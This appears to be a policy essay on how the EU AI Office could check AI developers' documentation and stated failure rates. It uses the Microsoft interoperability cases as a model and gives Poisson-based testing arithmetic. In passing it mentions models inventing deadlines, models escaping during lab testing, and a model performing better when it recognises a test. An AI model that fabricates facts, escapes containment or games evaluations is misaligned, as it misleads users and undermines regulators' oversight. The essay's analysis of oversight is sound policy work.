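Licence terms can stop developers from using even good documents, as Samba found. For AI, the obstacle is more likely to be confidentiality than price. If the benefits firm had to keep its developer's list of faults secret, it couldn't discuss them with a housing agency or give the list to an outside tester. Samba's agreement let its developers publish the code they wrote from Microsoft's documents. An AI developer could similarly let customers publish the tests and safeguards they build from its documents.

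Slow enforcement would help an AI developer more than it helped Microsoft, which kept selling server software while its rivals waited. The European Commission took almost 28 months after its 2004 decision to impose its first penalty for inadequate documentation. DeepSeek put out ten releases under one model name in nineteen months, a pace that would produce about fifteen in 28 months. By the time a regulator had forced the developer to describe the first release properly, it would probably no longer be in use.

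### Where a model differs from a protocol

An engineer can prove with one message that a protocol document gives the wrong length for a number. But if a safety document states that a model invents a deadline once in 1,000 conversations, one invented deadline doesn't disprove it, and 1,000 conversations without one don't either. A tester can only calculate how likely the results would be if the statement were true. The American committee's engineers could also look up the right answer in the Windows source code, but nobody can look up a failure rate in a model's parameters, so even a tester with complete access has to run the model and count the failures.

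Another difference is that Microsoft was writing for rivals, whereas a developer earns more when the benefits firm's product works. A developer therefore has less reason to write bad documents on purpose, although some developers sell coding assistants that compete with their customers' own. But customers also have more to lose by complaining than rivals such as Sun and Slack, which took Microsoft to the Commission.

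Finally, the committee spent years building software from documents about protocols that changed slowly, but a check on a model has to finish within weeks. Testers can save time by reusing the questions on the model's next version, so that only the marking has to start again.

### Checking a stated failure rate

The committee's best idea was to build something using only the document. For a model, the equivalent would work like this:

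1. The tester writes a test from the developer's document alone, and logs a defect wherever the document doesn't explain what the model was told, which tools it had or what counted as a failure.
2. The developer answers by a fixed date and corrects the document for every customer.
3. The tester runs the test on the same version of the model, and people mark the answers.
4. The tester compares the number of failures with a threshold that both sides knew beforehand.

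Suppose the developer states a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and the true rate is 3 in 1,000. In 3,000 independent tests, the stated rate would produce three failures on average and the true rate nine. The number of failures *X* roughly follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events. With an average of λ, the chance of at least seven failures is

P(*X* ≥ 7) = 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ⁶/6!).

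| True failure rate | Average failures in 3,000 tests | Chance of seven or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000, as stated | 3 | 3% |
| 2 in 1,000 | 6 | 39% |
| 3 in 1,000 | 9 | 79% |
| 5 in 1,000 | 15 | 99% |

If seven failures trigger an alarm, the tester wrongly challenges a true statement about 3% of the time and catches the false one about 79% of the time. An alarm at six failures would catch the false statement 88% of the time but wrongly challenge a true one 8% of the time. With 6,000 tests and an alarm at twelve failures, wrong challenges fall to about 2% and the tester catches the false statement about 95% of the time, but the marking takes 500 hours instead of 250. The test is poor at catching small exaggerations, such as a true rate of 2 in 1,000.

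A regulator shouldn't fine a developer after a single alarm, because it should expect one false alarm for every 30 true statements it checks. An honest developer's reported rate can also be wrong by chance. Suppose it ran 3,000 tests and accurately reported three failures, and the tester then sees nine in another 3,000. If the true failure rate were the same in both sets, chance would still split the 12 failures at least this unevenly, with more on the tester's side, about 7% of the time. The developer should therefore publish the number of tests along with the rate, and a regulator should repeat the test before it accuses anyone.

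Testing for a failure only in the situations that trigger it takes much less work. In the sample document for the benefits assistant, the model invented a date in 3.5% of the cases where a user asked for one and no document supplied it. A tester could ask 200 such questions and challenge that figure if the model invented a date in thirteen or more answers. This test would catch the error 97% of the time if the true rate were 10%, and would wrongly challenge the figure 2% to 3% of the time if 3.5% were correct. One person could mark the answers in about 17 hours.

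### What the tester needs

The tester needs the developer's method, above all the marking rules. Suppose the model fails once in 1,000 answers, but the marker also wrongly flags two good answers in every 1,000. The measured rate is then 3 in 1,000, and a developer who honestly reported 1 in 1,000 appears to have overstated the model's reliability. Someone should re-read every flagged answer, which is easy when a test of 3,000 answers produces only about nine. Finding failures the marker missed is harder, and would need a second marker to check at least a sample of the answers.

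The description of the method also has to include the number of different questions. Asking 100 questions 30 times each gives 3,000 answers, but answers to the same question tend to fail together. If the correlation between them is 0.1, the 3,000 answers give about as much information as 3,000 / (1 + 29 × 0.1) ≈ 770 independent ones.

The conditions include the standing instructions, the tools, the languages and the mix of cases, any of which can change the failure rate.

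The tester also needs a fixed version of the model, because otherwise the developer can dismiss any bad result by saying the model has since changed. This has to be the version customers get, with the same filters. Regulators have learned from cars that a product can be built to perform better during a test. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its diesel engines had software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution during it. A developer that knew which account belonged to the regulator could give it better service, or study its questions before the next test.

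### What the AI Office can now do

Under Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act, the AI Office may run such a check, evaluating a model when the information it has gathered is not enough to judge whether the developer is complying. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure, and has been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page.

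The AI Office can request access ranging from the ordinary API to the source code, the parameters and the servers that host the model, including every level of access the developer's own employees have. It can make the developer switch off logs that would record what the testers do, which deals with part of the Volkswagen problem. It can also appoint outside experts, after reviewing any contracts they had with the developer or its competitors in at least the previous twelve months. Unlike Microsoft's trustee, these experts have powers based in EU law.

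The procedure also protects the developer, which has at least 21 days to reply to preliminary findings against it, in up to 50 pages plus annexes. The Commission can fine conduct up to five years old, or ten if its investigation keeps restarting the limitation period, so retiring the model doesn't by itself prevent a fine. But the regulation sets no date by which the Commission must decide, and a fine for a retired model doesn't help the firm that built on it. In urgent cases the Commission can order temporary measures, even keeping a model off the market, but only if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, which invented deadlines probably wouldn't pose.

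The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the maximum fine as 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to developers with a turnover above €500 million, so one with €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, refuses access to a model, fails to take a measure the Commission has asked for, or gives the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

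That last ground could make up for a weakness in the rules. The EU's form has no row for failure rates, so a developer that gives its customers a false one might argue that it broke no rule. But if the AI Office asked for the same figure and the developer negligently repeated it, the Commission could fine the developer for that answer. The AI Office can also check customer documents with little effort. Developers of the most powerful models have to write up their evaluation results for the AI Office and a separate document for customers, so an official can compare the two to see which limitations are missing from the second. The law firm Wilson Sonsini, in *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), advises developers to keep their documents "internally consistent", which suggests that it expects someone to compare them.

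The Commission's first tool of choice is "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, according to its page on *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It reserves its formal powers for cases where these dialogues aren't sufficient. This is sensible for a new law, but Microsoft spent years agreeing to new plans under the American judgment without ever receiving a penalty. Dialogues about documents need deadlines, with consequences for developers that miss them.

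### The first months of enforcement

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its powers, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. According to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, 2026), the requests show that the office expects developers to have their documentation ready, and it asked those with systemic-risk models extra questions. Mätzler's firm, which represents developers before the office, describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative.

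Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reports that the EU sent the requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, and that they covered safety, security and how the companies train their models. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesman described the questions as mostly about safety and copyright. Neither article mentions questions about what developers give to downstream providers.

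The Commission then asked OpenAI and Anthropic a second round of questions about their models' break-ins. The questions covered how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Formal investigations could open that month, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. There is no sign yet of a fine or other final decision under the model rules.

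These would be awkward first cases because it is unclear whether the Act covers models that escape during testing (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). A case about missing documentation for a model already on sale would be less dramatic but legally much simpler.

The AI Office may not have the staff for many cases of either kind. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that 40 people work on AI safety. If ten people did nothing but mark answers, and each check of a 1-in-1,000 rate took 250 hours, they could check about 70 statements a year, or roughly two for each company that received a request. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk also summarises,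 three campaign groups and two members of the European Parliament asked the EU to build the capacity to verify what developers report about themselves, including their evaluation results.

### Daily penalties don't reach the models

The European penalties against Microsoft grew each day that its documents were inadequate. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act introduced similar penalties, but they don't seem to cover the documents that a benefits firm receives.

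According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75c* page, the AI Office may charge a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day that it fails to comply. These penalties apply only to operators under Article 75(1). The Act's definition of "operator" is broad enough to include a model's developer, but the European Commission's *Article 75* page shows that Article 75(1) is about AI systems, specifically those that a company builds on its own model and those inside very large online platforms and search engines. OpenAI could therefore owe daily penalties over ChatGPT, but not over the documents for a model that it rents to the benefits firm.

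Article 101 makes it slightly unclear whether the Commission can impose periodic penalties on model developers. It gives the Commission power to impose only fines, but tells it what to consider when setting "the fine or periodic penalty payment". The procedural regulation also mentions periodic payments in its time limits. A developer would certainly challenge a daily penalty that relied on this wording.

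The maximum fine is still large. For a company with an annual turnover of €500 million or more, it equals 219 days of maximum daily penalties, because 3% ÷ (5% ÷ 365) = 219. For a smaller company, the €15 million maximum equals even more days. But a company facing a daily penalty saves money by correcting its document sooner. A single fine that arrives years later gives it a much weaker reason to hurry, even though the Commission must consider how long the breach lasted.

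### The complaints channel for downstream providers

A downstream provider that doesn't get the documents it is owed can complain to the AI Office under Article 89(2). On 31 July 2026 the Commission published a form and an email address for doing so. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) limits the channel to breaches of Articles 53 to 55, the rules for model developers.

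The complainant has to explain why it counts as a downstream provider, so a hospital that bought its hiring tool from a software house can't complain. It can't use the European Commission's general complaints form either, because that form excludes Articles 53 to 55. If the hospital needs information about the model, it has to persuade the software house to complain.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 89* page, a complaint must include:

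- a point of contact at the model's developer;
- the relevant facts, the provisions concerned and the reason the firm thinks the developer broke them;
- anything else the firm considers relevant, including information it has gathered itself.

The Commission accepts complaints in any official EU language and encourages complainants to include supporting evidence. It will tell them if a complaint falls outside its remit. It is free not to open proceedings in response to a complaint, but if it does and later decides to drop them, it must first let the complainant comment.

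Some complaints are much easier to support than others. A firm whose developer signed the Code of Practice can attach its letter and show that nobody answered within the 14 days. A firm that thinks its developer understates a failure rate has to run thousands of tests first. A firm that has received a vague document has to argue that the document doesn't give a "good understanding" of the model, a phrase no court has interpreted. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* suggests that firms building on models check what their suppliers give them. A dated record of what arrived and what was missing would be good initial evidence for a complaint.

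It is unclear whether anyone has complained yet. The Commission handles complaints confidentially, so there could be several that outsiders don't know about.

### Whether a firm will accuse its supplier

A firm that complains through the channel must give its name and contact details. PPC Land, a marketing news site that read the channel's privacy statement, reports that the Commission keeps the personal data for ten years after closing the file and that the accused company can see the file to defend itself. The site considers the decision to complain as much commercial as legal.

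The procedural rules help a little. The developer gets access only after the Commission has issued preliminary findings, so it may never see a complaint that doesn't lead to any. Even then, the developer itself sees documents with business secrets and other confidential information removed. Normally only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts see the full versions. The complainant could also ask the Commission to keep its identity confidential. That request might succeed, because EU courts have accepted in competition cases that the Commission may withhold customers' letters from a dominant company that could retaliate against them. But redaction won't help much if the developer can guess who complained, for example because the complaint is about payslips, only three of its customers process payslips, and one of them wrote to it about the problem in March.

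A developer could retaliate without cutting the firm off, by answering its support questions more slowly, ending a discount, or leaving it out of early access to the next model. The firm would find it hard to prove the motive. It would also bear all the risk, even though its competitors would receive the better document too.

Other laws offer more protection than the complaints channel does.

| Rule | Who is protected | Against what |
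|---|---|---|
| American judgment against Microsoft | PC makers and software companies | Retaliation for supporting rival products |
| Digital Markets Act, Article 5(6) | Businesses and consumers using a gatekeeper's service | Attempts to stop them raising breaches with a public authority |
| EU whistleblower directive of 2019 | People who report breaches they learn of through work, and firms connected with them | Retaliation, including dismissal and the early cancellation of a contract |
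| AI Act, Article 89(2) | Downstream providers that complain | Nothing specific |

The whistleblower directive looks the most promising. The AI Office also has a separate tool that accepts anonymous reports, but the tool is for people with a professional connection to the companies concerned. An engineer at the developer plainly qualifies, but it is less certain that a programmer at the benefits firm does, as an employee of a customer.

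A similar ban would be simple to add to Article 89. The ban could stop developers from ending a contract or worsening its terms because of a complaint, and require a developer that does either within, say, a year of a complaint to prove its reasons. That would help against cancelled accounts but probably not against slow replies. Firms could also complain together. Article 89 gives downstream providers, but not their trade associations, the right to complain. An association could still write one complaint for twenty members to sign, which would make it harder for the developer to single out any of them.

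### Committee, trustee, complaints or lawsuits

A complaints system finds only the faults that customers notice and are willing to report. The Microsoft cases offer other models.

| Design | How it finds a bad document | Main weakness for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Standing expert committee | Tests the documents without waiting for a complaint | Expensive, and may pursue defects that no customer cares about |
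| Trustee | Has access to the developer's staff and records, and can settle disputes | Needs clear legal authority or the developer's consent |
| Complaints | Customers report what they can't get or what turns out to be wrong | Small customers depend on the company they would accuse |
| Private lawsuits | A harmed firm sues and obtains evidence through the court | Slow, costly and usually too late for the product |

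Private lawsuits are the least certain of these routes in Europe. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 88 Enforcement of the Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* reproduces the rule that the Commission has "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce" the model rules. A developer would argue that this bars private lawsuits in national courts. The firm could answer that it wants compensation, which the Commission can't give it. It could also cite a 2002 case in which the EU's top court let a fruit trader sue a competitor for breaking EU rules on naming grape varieties, although public inspectors also enforced those rules. No court seems to have decided this question under the AI Act. Even a firm with the right to sue would have to prove a loss and get past the disclaimers in its contract.

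Relying on complainants is also risky because the accused company can pay them to withdraw. Novell and RealNetworks both left the European case against Microsoft after settlements worth $536 million and $761 million. The Commission continued without them, but private lawsuits would have ended with the settlements.

A committee's random checks would be better at catching a developer that habitually understates its failure rates than one that publishes an isolated error. Suppose a developer publishes 50 failure rates, ten of them understated threefold, and the AI Office checks two at random each year with 3,000 tests apiece. The office would have a 29% annual chance of catching at least one false figure. If only one of the 50 were false, the chance would drop to about 3%. Complaints can direct testers to that figure. An official who receives three letters from firms about the model inventing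 deadlines knows which failure rate to check, and the firms don't have to run 3,000 tests to be taken seriously.

The AI Office could set up most of this with its existing powers. It can keep a standing list of independent experts, and Article 93 lets it make a developer's promises legally binding. It could use that article to obtain terms like those Microsoft accepted for Teams, with 30 days to correct a document and an arbitrator for disputes. Thirty days is a long time for a model that customers may use for only a year. The American committee never had a clear point at which to stop, because Windows was always there to test. A committee for AI could at least finish its work on each version when the developer retired it.
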